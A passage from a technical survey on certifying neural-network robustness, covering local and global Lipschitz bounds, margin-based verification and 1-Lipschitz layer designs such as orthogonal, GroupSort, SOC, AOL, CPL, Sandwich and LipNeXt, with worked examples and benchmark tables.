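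On the open ball of radius 2 around $x = 3$, the first unit of the one-dimensional network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \tfrac12$ receives values between 1 and 5, and the second receives values between 0 and 4, excluding the endpoints. Both units are therefore active throughout the ball, so the slope is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the certified radius is the full 2.

With a radius of 2.5, the second unit receives values from −0.5 to 4.5, so it becomes undecided. The slope is now $1 - s$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1, so the local bound is 1 and the certified radius falls to 0.5/1 = 0.5.

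### Choosing the ball

The larger ball thus gives the worse certificate. A ball of radius $R$ certifies its whole interior if

$$R \cdot L(R) \le g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the lead over the rival class and $L(R)$ is the local bound. In the example, the left-hand side is 0 at $R = 2$ and 2.5 at $R = 2.5$, against a lead of 0.5.

The exact local constant never falls as the ball grows, so the left-hand side rises with $R$, and binary search can find the largest radius that passes the test. Each step requires a new local bound. Certified robust accuracy at a given ε needs only one local bound per rival class, computed on the ball of radius ε, because a larger ball cannot certify an input that fails the test at ε.

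Intervals describe an ℓ∞ ball exactly, because it is a box. An ℓ2 ball of radius $R$ fits inside a box of half-width $R$, but for a CIFAR-10 image the corners of that box are $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. A program that starts from the box therefore bounds the Jacobian over many inputs that the certificate does not need to cover. It can avoid this at the first layer, where an input change of ℓ2 length $R$ changes the pre-activation of a unit with weights $w$ by at most $R\|w\|_2$.

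### Exact local constants

Intervals lose accuracy because they may mark a unit as undecided when no input in the ball switches it, and because they treat undecided units as switching independently. Splitting the input region corrects both errors. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) chooses an undecided unit and divides the region into a part where the unit is active and a part where it is inactive. It uses a linear program to check whether each part contains any inputs, then bounds the Jacobian on each part with intervals, and next splits the part with the largest bound.

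A part with no undecided units lies inside one linear piece of the network, so its Jacobian is constant and its bound is exact. When such a part has the largest bound of any part, that bound is the exact local Lipschitz constant. For a region with $p$ linear pieces, the search creates at most $2p - 1$ subproblems. The search works for any ℓp norm, and stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

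Bhowmick and colleagues tested it on a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 30 units, over a box with sides of 0.1. The first interval bound in the ℓ2 norm was 139.8 and took 0.2 seconds to compute. The exact constant was 19.5, about a seventh of that, and took 79 seconds. For a network with half as many hidden units, computing the exact constant took 3.4 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time.

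LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, gives the whole calculation to a mixed-integer solver, which optimises over continuous variables and variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each undecided unit has a binary variable $a$ for its mask. If the backward pass brings a derivative $J$ between $l \le 0$ and $u \ge 0$ to that unit, four inequalities encode the product $y = aJ$:

$$J - u(1-a) \le y \le J - l(1-a), \qquad l\,a \le y \le u\,a.$$

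Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = J$, and $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Further constraints tie each $a$ to the sign of the value entering the unit, so the only feasible masks are those that some input in the ball produces. In this form LipMIP handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, because linear constraints can express their values.

Exact Lipschitz constants can be used to measure the error of methods that need less computation. Jordan and Dimakis trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 units to separate handwritten 1s from 7s, and bounded the networks' Lipschitz constants over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1.

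| Method | Average time | Excess over the exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound, converted from ℓ2 | negligible | 213% |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 s | 63% |
| LipMIP with fractional masks | 0.23 s | 39% |
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0 |

An excess of 63% means that Fast-Lip's bound gives 61% of the radius that the exact constant would give, if the edge of the ball does not limit either. On small networks trained on synthetic data, where the region was the whole unit cube, the excess was 388%. The networks differ, but the larger excess over the larger region is consistent with the example above, since a larger region leaves more units undecided. The original comparison also includes the Network version of LipSDP, but Pauli and colleagues later refuted its supporting theorem, so that entry is not a proven bound.

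Stopping LipMIP early saves much time only if a loose answer is acceptable. On another set of networks trained on synthetic data, the full computation took 60 seconds on average. Stopping at a 10% gap between the solver's upper and lower bounds took 51 seconds, while stopping at a 100% gap took 15 seconds and gave a value 70% too large.

Having several classes increases the computation time further, because each rival class needs its own constant. For networks with 100 classes, computing the separate constants took 98 seconds per input. Computing a single constant that covers every pair took 6 seconds, but that constant was nearly five times as large, which would shrink the certified radius by the same factor.

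Jordan and Dimakis prove that the local Lipschitz constant in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm is hard even to approximate. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

Methods for larger networks keep the two passes but replace intervals with tighter bounds. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2019) improved Fast-Lip with a recursive procedure, RecurJac. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats the backward pass as an extension of the network and bounds the whole extended network with linear functions.

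The two methods differ at an undecided unit when the derivative $J$ arriving from later layers can have either sign. Suppose $J$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Its product with a mask entry between 0 and 1 is at most $\max(0, J)$. RecurJac replaces this limit with the constant 1.5, while Shi and colleagues use the line $\tfrac12(J + 1.5)$, which equals 0 at $J = -1.5$ and 1.5 at $J = 1.5$. Unlike the constant, the line keeps $J$ in the expression, so the program can trace $J$ back to the later weights, where contributions from different units may cancel.

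Shi and colleagues prove that no other line is tighter for a single unit, but this does not guarantee a tighter bound for the whole network. On one small network with an exact Lipschitz constant of 15.42, RecurJac gave 15.45 and the linear bounds gave 16.00. Branch and bound then reduced the linear bound to 15.42. It splits the undecided unit whose line leaves the largest estimated gap, bounds both cases, and keeps the larger bound.

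On MNIST, the average ℓ∞ bounds over 100 test images were as follows. The convolutional network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Method | Three-layer network | Time | Convolutional network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3,257 | negligible | 80,240 | negligible |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 s | 12,515 | 115 s |
| LipBaB, stopped early | 948 | 63 s | none | – |
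| Linear bounds | 688 | 5 s | 5,473 | 8 s |
| Linear bounds with branching | 397 | 52 s | 5,459 | 60 s |

Branching nearly halved the bound for the fully connected network but hardly changed it for the convolutional one, where a minute is only enough time to split a small share of the units. LipMIP did not finish on either network within two minutes. At 8 seconds per image, bounding the convolutional network at all 10,000 MNIST test images would take almost a day.

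The gain over the product bound grows with depth. For six-layer networks, Shi and colleagues reduced the bound from 365 million to 1.05 million on CIFAR-10, and from 87 million to 25,096 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The second reduction is by a factor of about 3,500, far more than the global methods achieved on deep networks, but the certified radius would still be tiny. In the ℓ∞ norm, a single Lipschitz constant $L$ for all the scores certifies a radius equal to the margin divided by $2L$. A margin of 10 on the TinyImageNet network would therefore certify a radius of 0.0002, or a twentieth of one level of an 8-bit image. The same margin on the three-layer MNIST network would certify about 0.013.

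Local bounds can lose all their advantage over global bounds on larger balls. Shi and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ radius for a three-layer network with 16 inputs and hidden layers of 64 units. The network's product bound is 33.0 at every radius.

| Radius | Exact constant | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
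| 0.1 | unfinished after 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | unfinished after 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

At a radius of 0.2, RecurJac's bound is twice the product bound. The linear bounds also exceed the product bound until branching reduces them to just below it. The global LipSDP bound, converted from ℓ2, is 27.3, which is smaller than all the local bounds. A program should therefore compute both a local and a global bound and use the smaller one.

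### Local semidefinite bounds

Linear bound propagation suits the ℓ∞ norm because it bounds each unit separately, and Shi and colleagues warn that it may become much looser in ℓ2. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, by Xu and Sivaranjani, works directly in ℓ2 and adds local information to the layer-by-layer semidefinite method of the previous section.

At each layer, a matrix $M$ summarises how far the earlier layers can stretch a change in the input. If $w$ is the row of weights into a unit, then $\sqrt{w M^{-1} w^\top}$ bounds how fast the value entering that unit can change. Within the ball, the value therefore differs from the one at the centre by at most this rate times the radius, which gives its range. The range narrows the unit's possible slopes, for example from $[0,1]$ to exactly 1 for a ReLU that stays active. The algorithm uses the narrower slopes to choose the layer's multipliers, updates $M$,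 and moves on to the next layer. The biases now affect the bound because they shift the value at the centre.

In the one-dimensional network at $x = 3$, both units have weight 1 and $M$ starts as the identity. A radius of 2 gives the ranges 1 to 5 and 0 to 4, as before. Both slopes are 1 on the open ball, so the layer is linear there, and the algorithm multiplies the layer's weights into those of the next layer, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$.

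Computing time grows linearly with depth, and the fastest version replaces every semidefinite program with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani report much tighter bounds than global methods gave and speedups of several orders of magnitude over conventional semidefinite methods. For very small balls, the bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the lowest value a local bound can reach. Their benchmark networks had random weights and only five inputs, and those in the smaller set had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units, so these results provide little evidence about image classifiers.

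The paper's formula for the steepest slope of tanh on an interval from $a$ to $b$, $1 - \tanh^2(\min\{|a|,|b|\})$, is wrong when $a < 0 < b$. For the interval from −1 to 2 it gives 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at zero, so a bound that uses it could be too small. The paper's general rule, which takes the largest slope over the whole interval, is correct and can be used instead when implementing the method for tanh units.

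### Training with local bounds

Huang and co-workers (2021) made a local bound efficient enough to use during training. For each training image, they find the units whose output is constant throughout the neighbourhood, delete the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices, and multiply the spectral norms of the smaller matrices. Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so the result is at most the product bound.

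Inactive units tighten this bound, but units that are always active do not. In the one-dimensional network, both units are active between 1 and 5, so neither can be deleted. The product stays at 2 and the certified radius at $x = 3$ at 0.25, although the true slope is 0. Huang and co-workers therefore also clip the activation function at a trainable upper threshold. A ReLU clipped at 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ with a single unit. That unit is constant above 1, so the method deletes it and certifies a radius of 2. An extra term in the loss function encourages more units to be constant near the training images.

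Huang and co-workers report higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier training methods achieved on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Local bounds still require extra computation after training, because a program must compute new unit ranges and spectral norms for every image it certifies. With a global bound, the program can compute the bound once and then certify each image using only the network's scores.

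### Bounds on curvature

Singla and Feizi (2020) bound how fast the gradient can change instead of how large it can become. If $g$ is the lead over a rival and no eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives exceeds $K$ in absolute value, then a perturbation of ℓ2 length $r$ leaves a lead of at least $g(x) - \|\nabla g(x)\|\,r - \tfrac12 K r^2$. With a lead of 2, a gradient of length 1 at the input, and $K = 1$, the lead stays positive up to $r = \sqrt5 - 1 \approx 1.24$. The best Lipschitz certificate was 1 in the earlier example, which had the same lead and a local constant of $1 + R$. The curvature bound certifies more because it starts from the gradient at the input and adds only its possible growth. Singla and Feizi strengthen this basic bound by solving a convex optimisation problem. Their method needs activation functions with bounded second derivatives, such as the sigmoid, which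 excludes the ReLU. It also needs a proven value for $K$, which can be loose in the same way as a Lipschitz bound.

### Bounding the margin directly

A certificate only has to prove that the lead stays positive throughout the ball, so a verifier can bound the lead directly without computing the Jacobian. Researchers first developed linear bound propagation for this problem.

The one-dimensional network shows what this can gain. In a ball of radius 2.4 around $x = 3$, the input lies between 0.6 and 5.4. The first unit is always active and outputs $x$. The second receives values from −0.4 to 4.4, and over that range its output lies below the line that joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, $\tfrac{4.4}{4.8}(x - 0.6)$. The score is therefore at least

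$$x - \tfrac{4.4}{4.8}(x - 0.6) - 0.5 \approx 0.083x + 0.05,$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.6$, where it equals 0.1. The prediction cannot change, so the verifier certifies a radius of 2.4. The same calculation succeeds for every radius below 2.5, the full boundary distance. The Jacobian route stops at 2 even with an exact local constant.

The advantage depends on the verifier. Plain interval bounds don't account for the fact that both units receive the same $x$. For a radius $R$ of up to 2, they give a lower bound on the score of $(3 - R) - (2 + R) - 0.5 = 0.5 - 2R$, which certifies a radius of only 0.25. Interval bounds on the Jacobian certify a radius of 2 at the same point, because the masks are known exactly and the two slopes cancel.

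Exact methods more clearly favour bounding the margin directly. A mixed-integer program needs to encode only the forward pass to decide whether any input in the ball changes the prediction. LipMIP, as Jordan and Dimakis explain, extends that formulation to the backward pass. It therefore solves a larger problem, and the radius it certifies can still be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. For a single prediction of an ordinary network, bounding the margin is usually a better use of computing time.

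Jacobian bounds are more useful when one calculation must cover many inputs. Jordan and Dimakis point out that a Lipschitz bound on a large region supports robustness claims about the whole region. Bounds on individual entries of the Jacobian also prove properties unrelated to class boundaries. Shi and colleagues took a network that predicts whether a person has a high income and varied one feature at a time over its full range. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the predicted confidence in a high income always rises with hours worked per week.

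Neither approach yet handles very deep networks easily. Shi and colleagues could not scale their method to ImageNet networks with tens of convolutional layers, and they say that verifiers that bound the outputs have the same difficulty.

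## Network layers that make the product bound nearly tight

The methods described so far compute tighter bounds for networks that are already trained. Another approach is to build and train the network with layers that keep the product bound close to the true Lipschitz constant. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and each certificate requires only evaluating the network once and dividing the margin between the top two logits by √2.

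Limiting the layer norms does not by itself tighten the product bound. The one-dimensional network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \tfrac12$ has two weight matrices of norm √2. Dividing both by √2, and scaling the biases to match, reduces the product bound from 2 to 1. It also halves every score and slope, so the bound is still twice the steepest slope, which is now 1/2. The certified radius at $x = 3$ stays at 0.25 because the score and the bound are both halved. For the bound to be tight, the network has to reach the slope that the bound allows.

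### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ is a square matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$. It preserves the length of every vector, which removes the mismatch between layers described earlier. Products of orthogonal matrices are also orthogonal, so a stack of orthogonal linear layers has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 at any depth.

The product bound can be loose even when every weight matrix has spectral norm 1, because different layers can shrink different directions. For example, if one layer halves only the second coordinate and the next halves only the first, ten such pairs have a product bound of 1 but a true Lipschitz constant of 1/1,024.

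Layers that change the width need rectangular matrices. A narrowing layer can have orthonormal rows, which preserve the gradient's length during backpropagation. A widening layer can only have orthonormal columns, which may remove part of the gradient. For example, the column $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ followed by the row $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ maps every input to 0, although both have norm 1.

### Activations that preserve the gradient norm

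*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) showed that the activation function also has to preserve the gradient's length. During backpropagation, a ReLU layer zeroes the gradient's component for every inactive unit, and weight matrices of norm at most 1 cannot restore the lost length.

They proved that a ReLU network with such weights must be linear if the gradient of its score has norm 1 almost everywhere. The same holds for the sigmoid, tanh and any other monotonic activation that acts on each unit separately and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

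Anil and colleagues therefore used activation functions that sort their inputs. MaxMin, which other papers call MinMax, divides the units into pairs and puts the larger value of each pair first, so (1, 3) becomes (3, 1) and (3, 1) stays the same. GroupSort does the same with larger groups, and FullSort sorts the whole layer. Sorting only rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every gradient.

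A ReLU network can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but both weight matrices then have norm √2, and scaling them to norm 1 reduces the output to $|x|/2$. A MaxMin network can compute $|x|$ exactly with both weight matrices at norm 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, sorting turns this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the output weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ give $|x|$.

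In a network of square orthogonal layers and MaxMin, the Jacobian is orthogonal wherever it exists, so the product bound is exact at every such input, whatever the biases. If the final layer has orthonormal rows, the difference between any two class logits has a gradient of norm √2, which is the slope the certificate uses.

The certified radius can still be too small, because the gradient can reverse direction while its length stays at 1. The score $|x| + 0.5$ has slope −1 below zero and 1 above it, and its certified radius at $x = 3$ is 3.5. But the score is positive for every input, so the prediction never changes.

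### How much of the permitted slope trained networks use

Anil and colleagues tested weights and activations separately. They trained three-layer networks to give real MNIST digits higher outputs than images from a generative model, and measured the difference between the two average outputs. Each network had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a larger difference means the network used more of the slope this bound allows.

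| Activation | Weights scaled to spectral norm 1 | Orthonormal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Changing only the weights and changing only the activation gave similar gains, and changing both more than doubled the result. On another task, the ideal solution was a cone with slope 1 in 128 dimensions. Three-layer networks reached 51% of the best possible objective with ReLU, 87% with MaxMin, and 100% with FullSort.

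They also trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights, scaled to give a product bound of 10, and computed the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the training images. The largest norm for the ReLU network was closer to 8 than to 10, while the GroupSort network came much nearer to the bound. Even for the ReLU network, replacing 10 with 8 would increase the certified radii by only 25%, whereas Tsuzuku and colleagues had estimated a factor of about 40 for their ordinary convolutional network.

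The ReLU network gained this steepness by giving up some non-linearity. As Anil and colleagues lowered the Lipschitz limit, units stayed active for more of the training images. In the worst case, about 10% of units were active for every image and so added no non-linearity.

A Jacobian spectral norm near the bound means only that some combination of the scores changes steeply with the input. The certificate depends on the gradient of one combination, the top score minus the runner-up. For this gradient to be near its limit at every input, all the Jacobian's singular values should be close to the bound. Anil and colleagues report that their GroupSort networks nearly achieved this, but they tested small, fully connected networks on MNIST.

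### Penalties that pull weights towards orthogonality

Cisse and co-workers (2017) introduced Parseval networks, which add the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ to the training loss. The penalty is zero only when the columns of $W$ are orthonormal. After each training step, a further step reduces the penalty by replacing $W$ with

$$W\big(I + \beta\,(I - W^\top W)\big).$$

This changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma + \beta\sigma(1 - \sigma^2)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. This is the simplest form of a 1971 algorithm by Björck and Bowie for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. But Anil and colleagues note that Parseval networks typically use a far smaller $\beta$, such as 0.0003. With that value, fifty steps raise 0.5 only to about 0.506, while the gradient of the classification loss keeps moving the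 weights in other directions.

A penalty does not guarantee a 1-Lipschitz network, because the weights' singular values can remain above 1. A certificate must therefore use the trained weights' actual norms.

Anil and colleagues instead apply the Björck–Bowie algorithm whenever the network uses a weight matrix, and differentiate through its steps. If the initial singular values are at most 1, no step with $\beta = 0.5$ can raise any of them above 1. Stopping early therefore makes the bound less tight but keeps it valid. They use two or three steps during training and 15 or more at the end. The computation is slow, since ten steps on a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix took 0.21 seconds.

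### Parameterisations that are always orthogonal

Most later methods let the optimiser change a matrix of free parameters, $\theta$, and use a formula to turn $\theta$ into a weight matrix that satisfies the constraint. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter (2021) applied to convolutions, starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, and computes

$$Q = (I - A)^{-1}(I + A).$$

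For a skew-symmetric $A$ with the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), the calculation is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns have length $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$ and are perpendicular, so $Q$ is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Replacing the entry 0.5 with 5 would also give a rotation, so the optimiser can change $\theta$ freely. Brau and colleagues collect the formulas for the other methods, which for a dense layer are as follows.

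| Layer | Weight matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP | repeated Björck–Bowie steps on $\theta$ | orthogonal in the limit |
| SOC | $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ | orthogonal |
| LOT | $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$ | orthogonal |
| Cholesky | $\theta L^{-\top}$, where $LL^\top = \theta^\top\theta$ | orthogonal |
| BRO | $I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | orthogonal |
| AOL | $\theta D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is diagonal and holds the row sums of $\lvert\theta^\top\theta\rvert$ | all singular values at most 1 |

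SOC must truncate the infinite series for the matrix exponential, $I + A + \tfrac12A^2 + \cdots$. For the same $A$, the first three terms give a matrix that lengthens every vector by 0.8%, so the layer is not quite 1-Lipschitz. Adding terms reduces the error but takes more computation.

The methods differ most on convolutions. Cayley, LOT and BRO each apply their own formula to every Fourier block of a circular convolution. Converting the result back to an ordinary convolution would give a kernel as large as the image, so the layer works on the transformed image instead. It therefore needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform at every evaluation, even after training.

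BCOP, SOC and AOL keep small kernels. BCOP, from *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, composes convolutions two pixels wide. Each one leaves some combinations of channels in place and shifts the rest by one pixel. After training, a program can compute the final BCOP or AOL kernel once and store it, but SOC still needs extra computation to apply its series to every new input.

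### Almost-orthogonal and residual layers

The AOL formula, by Prach and Lampert (2022), needs no iteration or matrix inverse. It divides each column of $\theta$ by a number large enough to keep all the singular values at or below 1. For example, it turns the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) into one with singular values 1 and 0.41, so the layer still shrinks one direction. If the columns of $\theta$ are already orthogonal, the formula makes them orthonormal. The exponent of $D$ must be −1/2. Hu and colleagues print it as −1, which would turn a single weight of 0.5 into 2.

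Convex potential layers (CPL) subtract a ReLU branch from the input:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\, W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The Jacobian is $I - 2M$, where $M$ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Its eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer never increases distances. With one input, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer is the earlier block $h - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, which equals $-|h|$. Here the residual connection lets ReLU units preserve the gradient norm. If $M$ had an eigenvalue of 1/2, the gradient along the corresponding eigenvector would become zero. SLL generalises CPL by giving each hidden unit its own scale in place of $\|W\|_2^2$.

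Hu and colleagues say that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, even if they do not start that way. They give no measurements, but a loss function that rewards large margins favors layers with slopes close to the maximum their Lipschitz bounds allow.

The Sandwich layer, by Wang and Manchester (2023), builds the semidefinite condition of LipSDP into the weights:

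$$h \;\mapsto\; \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh + b\big), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I,$$

where $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix and a form of the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$. The one-dimensional network fits this form exactly. Setting $\Psi = I$, $B = (1, 1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $A = (1, -1)^\top/\sqrt2$ gives $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$, and with biases of 0 and −1 the layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. The construction guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without solving a semidefinite program, and it certifies a radius of 0.5 at $x = 3$. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices would still give 2.

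### Penalising the bound itself

One can also train a network with ordinary weights and compute its product bound throughout training. GloRo, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), uses the bound to add a class that gets the highest score whenever the input cannot be certified at the chosen radius. Training the network to score the correct class above this one raises the margin and lowers the bound together.

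LiResNet, by Hu, Zou and co-workers (2023), uses linear residual blocks, $h \mapsto h + Wh$, and places the activations outside them. Power iteration can then estimate the norm of $I + W$ directly, which avoids the loose $1 + C_g$ rule. The training loss penalises the product of these norms.

Kuang and colleagues argue that penalising the product bound tends to make it tight. A large network can represent almost the same function with many different weights, so training can lower the bound while hardly changing the function. Their proof covers only the linear networks described earlier, where minimising the product recovers the true constant. They also cite Leino and co-workers, who observed that the product bound of a GloRo network became tight during training.

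### LipNeXt: updates that stay orthogonal

LipNeXt stores its weight matrices as orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser to keep them orthogonal. An ordinary update to the identity matrix might add the skew-symmetric matrix $A$ with rows (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0), and the resulting matrix would lengthen every vector by 0.5%. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by $\exp(A)$, which rotates it by 0.1 radians. To find $A$, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality.

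This uses the same exponential as SOC, but $A$ now describes one small training step instead of the whole weight matrix, so Hu and colleagues can cut the series off early. When the Frobenius norm of $A$ is below 0.05, they keep only $I + A + \tfrac12A^2$, and each update lengthens a vector by at most two parts in ten million. They use more terms for larger steps.

These errors accumulate, so a singular value decomposition replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. At regular intervals, the optimiser also returns to an earlier matrix and applies only half of the rotation made since then, which makes training more stable.

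Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt doesn't need one because it moves information between pixels without learned kernels. Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with circular padding. If such a convolution preserves the norm of every image, its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution can therefore only shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

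Their proof has a gap because it uses only the facts that the squared entries sum to 1 and the entries sum to 1 or −1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both conditions, and it preserves the norm on a circular image three pixels wide.

The theorem holds if a kernel of width $k$ acts on an image at least $2k - 1$ pixels wide and high. A convolution turns images with a single bright pixel into shifted copies of the kernel. To preserve all norms, these copies must be perpendicular to one another. If a one-dimensional kernel has more than one non-zero entry, with $a$ the first and $b$ the last, a copy can be shifted until its $a$ lines up with the original's $b$. No other non-zero entries overlap, so the dot product is $ab$, which is not zero. The same argument works in two dimensions with the first and last non-zero entries in reading order.

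The theorem applies to one channel at a time, and convolutions that mix channels can preserve the norm without being plain shifts, as BCOP and SOC do. LipNeXt combines shifts with mixing across channels. Each block computes

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X + p)) + b\big),$$

where $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, and $S$ shifts some channels by one pixel. By default, a sixteenth of the channels moves in each of the four directions and the rest stay in place. The step $R^\top S R$ is mathematically a convolution that reaches the four neighbouring pixels, of the same kind that BCOP composes, but shifting takes much less computation than a general convolution.

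The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it took the absolute value of only half the channels, it could represent MaxMin, because rotating a pair of units by 45 degrees turns one function into the other. After the last block, a pooling layer replaces each channel with its ℓ2 norm over all pixels. The blocks and the pooling layer preserve the gradient norm.

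Circular shifts move pixels from one edge of the image to the opposite edge, so the learned term $p$ is added to mark position. Zero padding also marks position but discards part of the signal. In tests by Hu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, circular shifts with $p$ gave a CRA of 73.2% at 36/255, against 72.6% for zero padding with $p$. Without $p$, zero padding was slightly better than circular shifts. Removing the shifts reduced the CRA to 53.6%, and shifting every channel reduced it to 67.4%.

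### Comparing the constructions

Prach, Brau and co-workers (2024) compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz layers. According to a tutorial by Brau and colleagues, the comparison showed that residual connections like those in CPL and SLL improve performance. The tutorial does not name a best layer, because the choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the target radius.

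BRO and LipNeXt are more recent. Lai et al. (2025) introduced BRO and compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 with extra training images generated by a diffusion model. Hu et al. reproduce the results.

| Method | Parameters | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 59M | 76.4% | 52.2% |
| Cholesky | 68M | 76.6% | 53.3% |
| SLL | 83M | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| Cayley | 68M | 77.7% | 54.3% |
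| Penalised bound | 83M | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| SOC | 83M | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| BRO | 68M | 78.3% | 54.5% |

At 36/255, the best and worst methods differ by only 1.9 percentage points. Each result has a standard error of about 0.4 points on 10,000 test images, so the order of the top four could easily change. The penalised bound, which does not force any layer to be orthogonal, does as well as the best orthogonal layers. This supports the argument by Kuang and colleagues that training can tighten the product bound.

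Computing time varies much more. On one machine with eight H100 processors, an epoch of ImageNet training took 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million. LipNeXt, with a billion parameters, took only 8.9 minutes, partly because it uses 16-bit arithmetic. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet sometimes overflowed at this precision, and the Fourier transforms in BRO networks need complex numbers, which take more memory and computation.

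### Sine and cosine units under the plain product bound

Kuang and colleagues question whether weights need special constraints. They replace each unit's activation with two outputs, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. Their squared slopes add up to $\sin^2x + \cos^2x = 1$, so the activation layer preserves the length of every small change in its input.

A layer with one input then computes $a\cos x + b\sin x$, a sine wave with amplitude $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Its steepest slope equals that amplitude, which is also the norm of the weights $(a, b)$, so the product bound is exact. These units need no biases, because changing $a$ and $b$ shifts the wave. The earlier example $\sin(x) + \sin(x + \pi)$ has $a = b = 0$ in this form, and the bound is correctly 0. But the wave is flat at its peaks, whereas MaxMin keeps the slope at its limit everywhere.

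The weights are unconstrained, and the training loss includes the product bound multiplied by a penalty coefficient. Every 200 steps, the program multiplies this coefficient by the ratio of the current bound to the target.

Kuang and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers under ten Lipschitz limits from 10 to 100. CPL had the lowest training loss at the three smallest limits, and the sine and cosine network had the lowest at the other seven. The table gives the losses at four of the limits.

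| Limit | CPL | Sandwich | ReLU, penalised product | Sine and cosine, penalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00031 | 0.00044 | 0.0033 | 0.00055 |
| 21.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

At the three largest limits, even the ordinary ReLU network with a penalised product had a lower loss than AOL, CPL, SLL and Sandwich. But at a limit of 10, its loss was about eleven times CPL's.

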